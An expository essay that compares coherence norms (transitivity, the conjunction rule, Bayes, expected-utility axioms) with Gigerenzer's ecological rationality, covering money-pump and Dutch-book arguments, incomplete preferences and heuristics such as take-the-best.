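# Ecological rationality versus coherence norms in judging human decision-making

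## Two standards for judging decisions

Researchers judge decisions by two main standards. Coherence is agreement among a person's own choices and beliefs. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should not then prefer water to tea. Correspondence is success in the world, such as accuracy, income, health or survival. In a large body of research from the 1970s on, psychologists treated coherence as the mark of rationality and counted departures from it as errors. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, and his colleagues argue for a different standard, ecological rationality, which is the degree to which a decision rule fits the structure of the environment in which someone uses it. They mostly study heuristics, which are rules that deliberately ignore part of the available information. Some heuristics violate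 coherence norms but still predict well. Critics reply that the norms still apply, or that one can explain these successes without abandoning the norms.

A set of beliefs can meet one standard and fail the other. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), describe someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and allows a 1% chance that it does. These beliefs are coherent because they add up to 100%, but they are badly wrong. Another person is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS and allows a 1% chance that it does not. These beliefs break the laws of probability because they add up to 100.9%, but this person would hand out the right drugs.

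Something like these coherent but false beliefs guided policy in South Africa under President Thabo Mbeki, whose government questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, restricted the use of a donated drug and obstructed grants for treatment. In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) compared the number of patients who received antiretroviral drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number who could feasibly have received them. Assuming coverage could have risen from 5% to 50% of those in need, they estimated that the shortfall led to about 334,300 deaths. The estimate falls to 226,800 if coverage could have reached only 40%, and rises to 503,300 if it could have reached 70%, roughly what neighbouring Namibia achieved.

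The percentages are illustrative, not a record of what any minister believed. The example shows that coherence is not enough for good decisions, which a defender of coherence can accept, and that a small incoherence can be harmless. It does not settle the harder question of whether anyone ever does better by staying incoherent, because the second person could become coherent without any loss by changing 1% to 0.1%. For beliefs, the two standards are logically connected. Real frequencies obey the laws of probability, so a person whose probabilities all matched them would be coherent. Nobody is that accurate, and short of perfect accuracy, becoming more coherent does not necessarily make a person more accurate.

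### The coherence norms

A coherence norm is a rule for judging choices or beliefs only by whether they agree with one another. Arkes and colleagues list more than a dozen that psychologists have used as tests of rationality. Four of them come up repeatedly in the dispute.

Transitivity is a norm for preferences. Writing A ≽ B for "the person likes A at least as much as B", it runs:

if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

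A person who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has circular preferences. In theory, a trader could use her as a money pump, charging her a little for each swap until she has the option she started with and less money.

The conjunction rule is a norm for probabilities:

p(A and B) ≤ p(A), and p(A and B) ≤ p(B).

Rain and wind tomorrow cannot be more likely than rain tomorrow, because every day with both is a day with rain.

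Bayes' rule fixes how probable A should be once one has learned B:

p(A | B) = p(A) × p(B | A) / p(B).

Suppose a room holds 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and a short description fits 20 of the engineers and 10 of the lawyers. If someone picks a person at random and the description fits, the chance that the person is an engineer is 20 in 30, or about 67%. Someone who treated the two groups as equally large would say 82%.

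Property Alpha is a norm for choices from menus of different sizes. If c(X) stands for what a person chooses from the set X, then:

if A is in c(X), and Y is a smaller set within X that still contains A, then A is in c(Y).

A diner who picks the chicken from a menu of chicken, fish and steak should still pick the chicken when the kitchen runs out of steak.

One can apply any of these rules without knowing what A and B are. This generality is a large part of their appeal, but Gigerenzer and his colleagues object to it. A person who consistently prefers poverty to wealth can satisfy all four rules.

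### What "correspondence" means, and to whom

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond introduced the contrast between coherence and correspondence to make sense of research traditions that had diverged. Some researchers, following Egon Brunswik, measured how accurately people judge things in their surroundings. Others gave people problems in logic or probability and checked the answers against a formal rule. People tend to look competent in the first kind of study and foolish in the second, and Hammond thought the choice of standard explained much of the difference.

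Hammond defined both terms narrowly. According to Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, he used correspondence to mean the fit between a judgment and the fact it is about, and coherence to mean consistency among the elements of one person's judgment. Both terms are now used more broadly. Some writers call a judgment coherent if it agrees with a formal model such as Bayes' rule, which is different from agreeing with the person's other judgments. Circular preferences conflict with each other regardless of any outside standard, but a student who gives one wrong number in answer to a probability puzzle may have contradicted nothing else she believes. She has departed from a standard that she may never have learned. Researchers have also counted as coherence the willingness to make trade-offs, so that a strength on one attribute can make up for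 a weakness on another. Polonioli points out that this has little to do with consistency. A buyer who will not give up any safety for a lower price can still be consistent.

Correspondence has taken on an even wider range of meanings. Some authors use it to mean only accuracy, while others include speed, economy of information, biological fitness and successful dealings with other people. Arkes and colleagues note three views of how the mind matches the world. For Roger Shepard the mind mirrors the world, for Brunswik it infers the world from imperfect evidence, and for Herbert Simon it fits the world as one blade of a pair of scissors fits the other. If correspondence means accuracy, it applies only to beliefs, because a preference, such as liking apples more than pears, cannot be true or false. It applies to preferences too if it includes fitness or health.

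Reaching one's goals is a third standard, close to what philosophers call pragmatism, and a person can meet it without being accurate. A hiker who takes every curved stick for a snake, for example, is often wrong but rarely gets bitten. Polonioli would replace Hammond's terms with rule-based rationality (whether a person follows the right norm) and goal-based rationality (whether she gets what she wants). This contrast is closer to what the two sides argue about, since Gigerenzer's group counts goals such as transparency and accountability as well as accuracy. The two kinds of rationality are still hard to separate, because a utility function in expected-utility theory sums up what a person wants, and a defender of the theory will say that following its rules is how one pursues goals sensibly. Correspondence in the wide sense, meaning success in the world by some measure outside the person's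 other choices and beliefs, is still a useful term as long as one asks which measure each study used.

### Small worlds and large ones

How useful a coherence norm is to a decider depends partly on how much she can know beforehand. The statistician Leonard Savage, who published his axioms for rational choice in 1954, described a decision using a set S of possible states of the world and a set C of possible consequences. An action assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With two states and three actions, there are only six possible outcomes. This is a small world, in which the decider knows all the states and consequences in advance, whereas in a large world she does not know them all.

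Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, uses this idea to separate situations that people often run together:

| Situation | What the decider can know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | All states and consequences, with their probabilities | Roulette |
| Ambiguity | All states and consequences, but not the probabilities | A slot machine with an undisclosed bias |
| Uncertainty | Only some of the states or consequences | Launching a new product |
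| Intractability | The rules of a well-defined problem, but not the best action, which nobody can compute | Chess |

Risk and ambiguity belong to small worlds, while uncertainty belongs to large ones. Chess is an unusual case because its rules are completely clear, but it has around 10^120 possible games, too many for any person or machine to go through.

The terms can confuse newcomers because many economists and psychologists say "uncertainty" where the table has "ambiguity" or even "risk", and some deny that any further category exists. The economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in 1921. Milton Friedman later rejected the distinction, arguing that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. If Friedman is right, the table's third row is not distinct from the second.

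In *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, Gigerenzer (2019) concludes from Savage that the axioms can tell people how to decide only in small worlds, if they can do so at all. This has good support in Savage, who wrote that it would be "utterly ridiculous" to plan one's whole life in advance for every possible state of the world, and that even a picnic or a game of chess was too much to plan this way. Savage proposed instead to cut a small, manageable problem out of the large one and apply the theory to that, though he admitted that he could not state any general rule for where to cut. A defender of the axioms can therefore say that they apply to any problem once somebody has simplified it. Gigerenzer answers that the simplified solution may not carry over to the original problem, and that one can instead study which rules work in the large world as it stands. Savage's admission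 supports this answer, because much of the difficulty in a real decision lies in simplifying it.

### Three research programmes

Expected-utility theory is the oldest of the three programmes in the dispute. It represents a person as choosing the action a with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s),

where p(s) is the probability of state s, u(a, s) is how much she values what a leads to in that state, and the sum runs over all states. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms, transitivity among them, chooses as though maximising such a sum. Savage extended the result to cases where the probabilities are the person's own degrees of belief. As Gigerenzer stresses, a proof of this kind does not by itself tell anyone to obey the axioms. Savage did recommend them, as a way to check his own decisions for consistency.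 Friedman defended the theory on other grounds again, as a tool for prediction that need not describe anyone's thinking.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman set out the heuristics-and-biases programme in *Science* in 1974, arguing that people judge probabilities by a few mental shortcuts, which usually serve them well but sometimes lead to systematic error. They doubted that people follow the laws of probability but still used those laws to define the right answer, so they treated judgments that departed from them as errors. This reversed the more favourable view in a 1967 review of 110 articles, in which Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach found the laws of statistics a good first approximation to how people draw inferences. By 2020 the review had 479 citations and the 1974 article more than 15,000.

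Ecological rationality, the research programme of Gigerenzer's group, starts from Simon's scissors metaphor, which holds that one cannot explain how well a mind works by looking at the mind alone. Arkes and colleagues set out the method in four steps. The researcher identifies the person's goal, the available strategies and the structure of the environment, then works out the conditions under which one strategy reaches the goal better than another. Much of this work uses computer simulation and mathematics to compare statistical models with heuristics such as take-the-best, which bases a decision on a single piece of information.

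In February 1990, Gigerenzer gave a talk in Tversky's department at Stanford on how to make cognitive illusions disappear, and he published a revised version in 1991. Kahneman and Tversky replied in *Psychological Review* in 1996, and Gigerenzer answered them the same year. The exchange was mainly about whether Kahneman and Tversky's norms applied to the questions they had asked. In 1999, Gigerenzer's group set out its positive programme in the book *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*. Three philosophers, Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop, named the dispute the "rationality wars" in 2002. In 2016, Arkes and colleagues searched the literature for evidence that incoherence harms people and found little. Gigerenzer's retrospective, which appeared online in November 2024, is the fullest short history of the dispute. He calls it the view of a contestant, and his unflattering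 label for the older theory, "Cold War rationality", should be read as coming from one side.

### Which questions are about fact

Researchers can test much of the disagreement empirically. They can measure how often people's preferences run in a circle, whether people stop choosing this way once it costs them money, and whether a heuristic that ignores most of the data predicts better than a model that uses all of it. Experiments cannot settle whether circular preferences are irrational in a person who never loses by them, or whether the laws of probability determine the right answer to a question about one fictional person. They also cannot settle whether wealth or accuracy should count when a strategy makes someone richer but less accurate.

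Samuels, Stich and Bishop thought the real dispute was over how rational people are, with one side calling the glass half empty and the other half full. Gigerenzer rejects this reading because he thinks the dispute is over what counts as rational. He seems right, since two researchers could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether the participants had reasoned badly.

Empirical evidence can bear on the coherence norm in one case. If the reason to be coherent is that incoherent people lose money or health, then the scarcity of evidence for such losses weakens the norm, although Arkes and colleagues caution that a lack of evidence for losses is not evidence that there are none. Evidence about losses cannot refute the norm if the reason is instead that circular preferences give a person no stable answer to what she wants. Gigerenzer argues that psychology can be normative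 in its own way, because research can show which rule people ought to use given a goal and an environment. These recommendations depend on someone having supplied the goal, so a defender of coherence can accept all of them and still ask whether a person's goals fit together.

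## The case for coherence as a norm

Defenders of coherence start by distinguishing good decisions from lucky ones. A doctor can choose the best available treatment and still lose the patient, and a drunk driver can get home safely. In a 1999 guide to decision-making that Arkes and colleagues quote, John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa called judging decisions by their consequences an "erroneous view". Chance partly determines outcomes but not coherence, which a person can check before she knows how her decisions will turn out.

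This explains why one might want an internal standard, but not why the standard should consist of transitivity and the laws of probability. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1981 that there was general agreement on some elementary requirements of consistency, but agreement alone does not justify them. Two classic arguments try to supply a reason. In each, an incoherent person accepts a series of steps that leads to a loss she could have avoided.

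### The money pump

Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the first argument to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. In their example, Mr S. is considering three university posts: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) and assistant professor at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the better title is worth more to him than the extra $500. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a better title. Each preference is reasonable by itself, but together they form a cycle.

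Suppose Mr S. holds the contract for A, and the dean charges him $1 for every change.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Why he accepts | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | He prefers C to A | $1 |
| 2 | C | B | He prefers B to C | $2 |
| 3 | B | A | He prefers A to B | $3 |

He now has the contract he started with and $3 less, and the dean can begin again.

Other sensible-looking rules also produce circular preferences. Suppose someone compares options on three criteria and prefers whichever is better on at least two of them. If the first criterion ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A defender of transitivity can therefore claim that circular preferences are faulty as a set, even though each is fine on its own, without thinking that the people who hold them are stupid.

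### The Dutch book

The second argument, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, is like the money pump but concerns beliefs instead of preferences. Suppose a woman gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. If she values bets by her probabilities, she will consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she gets back $1 and loses 20 cents whatever the weather.

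If her two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy the tickets instead of selling them. At 0.4 and 0.4 she would sell the pair for 80 cents and then have to pay out $1. Only probabilities that add up to exactly 1 protect her from both schemes.

Violating the conjunction rule also exposes a person to a Dutch book. Suppose she assigns a probability of 0.3 to "rain and wind" but only 0.2 to "rain". The bookmaker sells her a $1 ticket on rain and wind for 30 cents and buys from her a $1 ticket on rain for 20 cents, which leaves her 10 cents down. If it rains and is windy, she collects $1 and pays out $1. If it rains without wind, she pays out $1 and collects nothing. If it stays dry, neither ticket pays. She loses at least 10 cents in every case.

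Conversely, if a person's probabilities obey the laws, no set of bets at prices that match them can guarantee her a loss. The argument assumes that the price she will pay for two tickets together is the sum of what she would pay for each alone. Someone who looked at the rain and no-rain tickets side by side would probably see that the pair is worth exactly $1 and refuse to pay more.

### What the representation theorems prove

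The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are often cited together with these arguments, but they do a different job. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences over prospects, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. A person's preferences fit the expected-utility formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Here X ≻ Y stands for "she strictly prefers X to Y", and pX + (1 − p)Z for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise:

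- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
- Transitivity, as already defined.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every p between 0 and 1. Mixing both options with the same third thing leaves the preference as it was.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y and some other lottery between them is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

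Researchers still use these four axioms to test rationality. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) applies them to language models.

Savage derives the probabilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern take as given. If a person's preferences among actions satisfy Savage's axioms, we can work out from those preferences alone a utility for each consequence and a probability, or degree of belief, for each state of the world. She will always prefer the action with the higher expected utility, calculated from these utilities and probabilities.

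Both theorems leave a person's goals open, so someone who consistently prefers poverty to wealth can satisfy every axiom. Savage's theorem also sets no limit on how false that person's beliefs can be. Many defenders see the freedom over goals as a strength because it lets each person decide what is worth wanting.

Neither theorem involves trades, bets or losses, a point the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, stresses in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Many writers have claimed that some theorem proves that anyone who does not maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by her own standards than another she could have followed. Thornley examined the usual candidates and found that none proves this. The Dutch-book results do concern sure losses, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. Several readers objected to the title because the theorems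 plainly have something to do with coherence, but that objection does not affect Thornley's substantive point. Anyone recommending the axioms needs a further argument, and the money pump is the main one on offer.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the fullest version. He builds a money pump for each axiom except continuity, for which he finds only a scheme that comes close to one, in which the victim pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of getting anything.

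### What the simple pump takes for granted

The dean's scheme works on Mr S. only if several things are true:

- The dean can keep making offers.
- Mr S. will pay something each time to get what he prefers.
- He treats each offer as if it were the last, with no thought for what comes next.
- He gives no weight to the trades he has already made.
- His preferences are complete, at least to the extent that he has a definite preference between each pair of posts.

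The first is the least troublesome in theory, since the argument requires only that such offers be possible. Critics have used each of the others to avoid the argument's conclusion.

### Looking ahead

The philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that a person who knows which trades are coming can see that some of them are not in his interest. Mr S. can reason backwards from the last offer. If he holds B, he will pay to get A, so accepting B at the second trade means ending up with A and $3 less. He would rather stop at C, having paid $1, so he makes the first trade and refuses the second. Nobody has exploited him, because he has paid $1 for a post he prefers to the one he had.

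Gustafsson accepts that this defeats the simple pump. A pump that depends on the victim's ignorance proves little, because anyone can lose to someone who knows more. But in another pump, which he developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz, the victim knows every offer in advance. Mr S. again starts with A.

| Stage | The offer | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay $1, keep A and be left alone | Go to stage 2 |
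| 2 | Swap A for B, free of charge | Go to stage 3 |
| 3 | Swap A for C, free of charge | Keep A |

At stage 3 he would take C, which he prefers to A. His choice at stage 2 is therefore between B and C, and he would take B. That makes his choice at stage 1 one between B and A less $1, and he pays the dollar because he prefers A to B by more than that. Refusing all three offers would have left him with A for free, but he pays because he foresees his later choices.

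Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) had already described a money pump that works on people who look ahead, by repeating any offer the victim turned down. But its argument relied on what the victim would do after making an irrational choice, and it is not obvious that he should still trust himself to be rational at that point. In Gustafsson's newer scheme, the victim pays at the first stage and the dealing ends there, so the argument needs only the weaker assumption that he stays rational, and expects to, as long as he has made no mistake. Gustafsson also extends the sequence until the payment passes $1 million, provided that the circular preferences persist when every option is changed by a small amount of money.

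So foresight alone does not protect Mr S. But this reply requires a much stranger exploiter, one who announces the whole sequence and is believed by the victim.

### Sticking to a plan

A resolute person makes a plan and carries it out, even when he would choose differently without the plan. Mr S. could resolve at the start to refuse all three offers, and he would keep A at no cost. Edward McClennen developed this idea in the 1980s, and many critics of money-pump arguments rely on it.

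Gustafsson asks what happens at stage 3, when Mr S. has a free offer of C and still prefers it to A. Mr S. may turn it down against his all-things-considered preference, which looks irrational at that moment. Or the plan may have changed his preferences, so that he now prefers A to C. His preferences are then no longer cyclic, which is the result the argument was meant to produce. Or the plan may bind him to refuse C, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. But the ability to bind himself is an extra option that was not in the original problem, and he will not use it if it costs enough.

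Finally, Mr S. may care about keeping to his plans for their own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational too, because whatever reasons Mr S. had for the plan at stage 1 no longer apply at stage 3. This argument relies on Decision-Tree Separability, Gustafsson's name for the premise that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options still open to the person.

This premise is much easier to doubt than the arithmetic of the pump. Many people think that deciding to do something gives them some reason to do it. Rabinowicz takes a more moderate position in *Money Pump with Foresight*. He agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality does not require anyone to be resolute. A rational but irresolute Mr S. can therefore still be exploited, but a defender of transitivity needs Gustafsson's stronger claim to fault a resolute one.

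### Refusing to trade

Mr S. could also protect his money by never paying for anything. Gustafsson answers that a strict preference for C over A must have some margin, so Mr S. must be willing to pay some price, however small, for C instead of A. If even one cent is too much, the exploiter can ask him to accept a small chance of losing one cent. If he refuses even that, he hardly prefers C in a sense that matters to his choices.

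Schick also suggested a subtler way to refuse, which relies on memory. By the third trade of the simple pump, Mr S. knows that he once had A for nothing. He may prefer A less $3 to B in general, but still prefer B to "A less $3, when I could have kept A". He can then decline the last trade without going against any of his preferences.

Gustafsson replies first that by the third trade the chance to keep A for nothing has gone, and that caring about it is like finishing a bad meal because one has paid for it. His second, stronger reply is that if any difference in how an outcome came about makes it a different outcome, no sequence of choices could violate transitivity, and the norm would rule nothing out. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only where it is rational to care about the difference.

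Some differences in history do seem worth caring about. The economist Mark Machina describes a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Once Abigail wins the toss, the mother strictly prefers to give her the treat, although nothing else has changed. Gustafsson replies that a treat fairly given is a different outcome from a treat unfairly given, and this seems right. But it makes the transitivity norm less purely formal than it looks, because nobody can apply it without first judging which differences a person may reasonably care about.

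### Incomplete preferences

Thornley's objection goes furthest because it challenges the completeness axiom. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but it may not. In that case she has what Thornley and Gustafsson call a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent her preferences, because assigning the egg and the album equal numbers would mean she is indifferent, and assigning them unequal numbers would mean she prefers one.

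A person can have complete preferences without having considered every possible pair of options. Gustafsson compares her to a calculator, which stores no sums but can work out any sum on request. He thinks her preferences have a gap only if she would still fail to rank two options after comparing them.

Someone could try to money-pump her by offering two swaps. She first swaps the egg for the album, which she does not think worse. She then swaps the album for the egg less a dollar, which she does not think worse than the album. She ends up with the egg she started with and one dollar less. But her preferences don't require her to make either swap, so Thornley proposes that she never choose anything she likes strictly less than something she has already turned down. Once she has turned down the egg, she will not accept the egg less a dollar. This policy protects her from every money pump that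 exploits gaps in her preferences. It also never makes her act against a strict preference, provided her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she can reason backwards.

Gustafsson has a longer money pump that does force such a person to pay, but it relies on Decision-Tree Separability. The policy violates that principle by design, since it makes her choice depend on an option she no longer has. Gustafsson finds it hard to see what would be irrational about dropping the policy at the second swap, when she does not prefer the album to what is on offer. Thornley can accept this point. He was arguing against the prediction that advanced AI systems will come to maximise expected utility, so he only needs to show that an agent could follow the policy and would have good reason to.

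In reply to Thornley's post, one commenter argued that an agent which stays consistent with its past choices will eventually look to an observer as though its preferences were complete. Another pointed out that this policy requires memory, which uses resources. A critic held that only outward behaviour matters, and Thornley responded with the example of an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of trades, so an observer has to settle what its preferences are about before drawing conclusions from its behaviour.

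John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), objected that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better, even by its original preferences, if it commits in advance to a more complete set, so leaving the gaps would be a losing strategy. Petersen replied the same year, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, with theorems meant to show that agents with gaps need not follow losing strategies.

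If Thornley is right, the case for coherence no longer supports the full expected-utility theory, because Gustafsson uses completeness as a premise in his arguments for the other three axioms. It still supports the ban on cycles of strict preference. The money pump against Mr S. works without completeness, and Thornley's policy cannot help him because it assumes that strict preferences are transitive.

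Other coherence norms may also bind a person whose preferences have gaps, so one can give up completeness and still hold that preferences must fit together. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and somebody adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now gives the same chances of the same things as the right, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must prefer the improved gamble in such cases. The rival view permits her not to, because whichever way the coin fell, she would not think the right box's contents worse than the left's.

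### Two readings of a sure loss

If the money pump and the Dutch book both work as intended, there are two different accounts of what they prove. On the first, incoherence is bad because it gets people exploited. On the second, the contradiction itself is bad, and the loss only reveals it.

The Dutch book illustrates the second reading. The woman with the rain tickets values each at 60 cents, so she values the pair at $1.20. She also knows that the pair is worth exactly $1, because one ticket must pay. She had therefore put two prices on the same pair before any bookmaker appeared.

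The contradiction in a circle of preferences is harder to find, because the pump spreads its trades over time. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted arguments from loss only when all the choices happen at once, so his view supports the argument from the rain bets but not the one from the dean's trades. Rabinowicz disputes this in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006). But a defender of transitivity can meet Levi's condition without settling that dispute, by offering Mr S. all three contracts at once and asking him to take one. Whichever he takes, he would rather have one of the others. Gustafsson has suggested that this may be the only argument intended in the 1955 paper. It involves no payment or second trade, but it still shows that Mr S.'s preferences cannot determine which contract he should choose.

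On the first reading, the norm depends on facts such as how often people meet someone who can exploit them, how much they lose, how quickly they learn, and how much time and effort it would take them to become coherent. The search by Arkes and colleagues for people who had actually been money-pumped is therefore the right kind of evidence.

On the second reading, the same evidence is irrelevant, as Gustafsson says in reply to Arkes and colleagues. He thinks people who change their preferences once the dean starts charging have learned the lesson of the argument, and he would be more worried if otherwise rational people let the dean go on. He also thinks it does not matter that nobody is likely to meet such a dean, because being rational cannot depend on luck. In his view, if a set of preferences would force its owner into an irrational choice in even one possible situation, it is irrational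 in every situation.

The argument depends heavily on this last principle, and some on the coherence side are unsure that being exploitable proves irrationality. Rabinowicz questioned it in 2000. Someone who judges a decision rule by how it performs in the environments where people use it has no reason to accept the principle, because a rule that works well in every real situation would count as irrational if it could be exploited in one far-fetched situation.

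Many psychologists have warned that incoherent people will end up poorer or less healthy, and have recommended training or policy to prevent this. The second reading cannot support these warnings, because they are claims about consequences. They depend on the first reading and need evidence of actual losses.

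## The case for ecological rationality

If incoherence matters because it leads to worse outcomes, one can also look directly for rules that work, whether or not they satisfy the axioms. This approach draws on Simon's image of scissors, in which one blade is the structure of the task and the other is the person's computing abilities.

Simon had argued since the 1950s that people "satisfice", meaning that they take the first option that is good enough. A house-hunter who satisfices sets a standard, views houses one after another and buys the first that meets it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, complained that psychologists had kept only half of Simon's idea. They used "bounded rationality" to mean that people have limited minds, neglected the structure of the environment, and so still treated the axioms as the ideal that people fall short of. When the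 environment is considered too, a simple rule may be good in its own right if it suits the environment where it is used.

Catching a ball is a standard example. Richard Dawkins wrote that a fielder behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton describe the gaze heuristic, which needs no equations. Once the ball is high in the air, the fielder fixes her gaze on it, starts running, and adjusts her speed to keep the angle of her gaze constant.

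The geometry is simple. If h is the ball's height above her eyes, d its horizontal distance from her and α the angle of her gaze, then

tan α = h / d.

Keeping α constant keeps d in proportion to h, so d is zero when the ball comes down to eye level. She can ignore the ball's speed and spin, the wind and the air resistance, because any effect they have on the ball's path changes the angle, and she corrects for that by running. She reaches the place where the ball comes down without being able to predict it beforehand.

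The rule of keeping a constant angle of gaze to the ball fails if the ball has only just left the bat. The fielder then has to change the last step of the rule and run so that the image of the ball rises at a constant rate. If the image speeds up as it rises, the ball will land behind her and she should run back, and if it slows down she should run forward. Birds, bats and dragonflies also hold a constant angle to their prey, as dogs do when they chase a Frisbee.

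This is a good argument against assuming that a hard problem needs a hard calculation, but it has little bearing on coherence norms. A fielder who uses the gaze heuristic doesn't have to assign probabilities or rank options, so nothing she does could violate transitivity or Bayes' rule. To find a conflict with those norms, one has to look at rules for comparing options.

### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed take-the-best as a model of how people compare two things from memory, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. It relies on cues, which are pieces of information that help to predict the answer. A person who recognises only one of the cities picks that one. If she recognises both, she follows three rules:

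- Search: go through the cues from the most valid to the least valid.
- Stopping: stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
- Decision: infer that the city with the positive value on that cue is the larger.

The validity of a cue is the share of correct answers it gives when used alone,

v = R / (R + W),

where R is the number of right inferences and W the number of wrong ones. Pairs that do not differ on the cue don't count. Germany had 83 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants when Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rule, which makes 3,403 pairs. In about 30% of the pairs, one city had a football team in the top league and the other did not. The city with the team was the larger in 87% of these cases, so the cue has a validity of 0.87. Being the national capital has a validity of 1, but it separates the two cities in only 2% of pairs.

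Here are two made-up cities, with the validities that Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated for six of their nine cues:

| Cue | Validity | Altmar | Brunnfeld |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | no | no |
| Top-league football team | 0.87 | yes | no |
| Intercity rail stop | 0.78 | no | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | no | yes |

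A person using take-the-best stops at the football team and picks Altmar. She never considers Brunnfeld's railway station, state government or university. Someone who counted the positive cues would pick Brunnfeld by three to one.

Take-the-best allows no trade-offs because later cues can never override an earlier one. The decision theorists Keeney and Raiffa, who objected to judging decisions by their consequences, called a closely related rule "naively simple" and thought it would rarely pass a test of reasonableness. Gigerenzer and Goldstein point out that Keeney and Raiffa reported no such test.

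Refusing to make trade-offs is sometimes sensible. Gigerenzer and Goldstein imagine someone in deep financial trouble who has two ways out, one of which involves killing a person, and no amount of money would make up for that. But nobody has a moral reason to rank a football cue above a railway cue when guessing populations, so the case for take-the-best has to rest on how the cues are related to population.

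### When later cues cannot change the answer

The obvious rival is a linear rule, which gives each object a score,

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ,

and picks the object with the higher one. Each x is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and each w is the positive weight of a cue. Suppose the linear rule ranks the cues in the same order as take-the-best, and that objects A and B first differ on cue j, where A has the 1. The earlier cues cancel out. The worst that can happen to A after that is that B has every later cue and A has none, so

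S(A) − S(B) ≥ wⱼ − (wⱼ₊₁ + … + wₖ).

If each weight is at least the sum of all later ones, the right-hand side is never negative and the linear rule never prefers B. If each weight is strictly greater than that sum, the linear rule always picks A, as take-the-best does. The weaker condition differs only in allowing ties. With weights 2, 1 and 1, for example, the profiles (1,0,0) and (0,1,1) both score 2. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) gives the strict version and credits the proof to Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage.

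| Weights | Score of (1,0,0) | Score of (0,1,1) | Linear rule picks | Take-the-best picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | (1,0,0) | (1,0,0) |
| 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 1 | 1.7 | (0,1,1) | (1,0,0) |

The first set of weights works like the digits of a number. Anyone comparing 500 with 499 can stop at the first digit, because the two nines in 499 cannot make up for its smaller first digit.

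Gigerenzer and colleagues also compare take-the-best with simply counting positive cues. In most small environments (fewer than 1,000 objects), take-the-best is more accurate if cues are scarce, meaning that there are no more cues than the minimum needed to give every object its own profile (three yes/no cues for eight objects, for example). Counting improves as cues are added, because later cues make up for mistakes in earlier ones. With every possible imperfect cue available, counting would make no mistakes, so the theory also predicts where take-the-best will do badly.

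Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* examined how often real data have a structure that helps simple heuristics, using 51 data sets from fields such as medicine, sport and transport. Each data set had 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 attributes. Şimşek fitted linear rules by regression and applied them to pairs of objects left out of the fitting, using first the original numbers and then yes/no cues made by splitting each attribute at its median.

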